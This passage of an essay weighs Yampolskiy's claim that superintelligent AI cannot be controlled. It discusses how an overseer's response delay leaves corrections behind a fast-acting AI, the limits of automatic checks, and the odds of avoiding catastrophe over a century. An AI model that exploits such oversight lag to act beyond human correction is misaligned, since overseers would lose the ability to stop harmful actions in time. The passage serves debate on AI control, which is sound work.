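Delay gives Yampolskiy's conclusion better support. An overseer who took 95 seconds to respond, as the debaters did, would be about 95 actions behind an AI that acted once a second. If the effects of those actions grew quickly, the overseer's corrections would come too late. Engineers could slow the AI down or build in automatic checks, but the checks would have to work without a person's judgement.

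Yampolskiy also sets a very high standard for control. He points out that an AI can't obey the order "Disobey!", because obeying it would mean disobeying. But an employee couldn't obey that order either, and employers still have a good deal of control over their staff.

His more serious reason for demanding certainty is that people can recover from most software failures but would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe. He therefore thinks safety would require extremely complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs this argument from an interview in which he compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

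But even permanent safety doesn't require the risk to be zero. If the chance of a catastrophe stayed at 1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of getting through a century without one. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth of its value each year, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be about 90%. Nobody knows whether people could reduce the risk that quickly. To find out, they would need to estimate how often their safeguards will fail, which they might be able to do without predicting the AI's next action.
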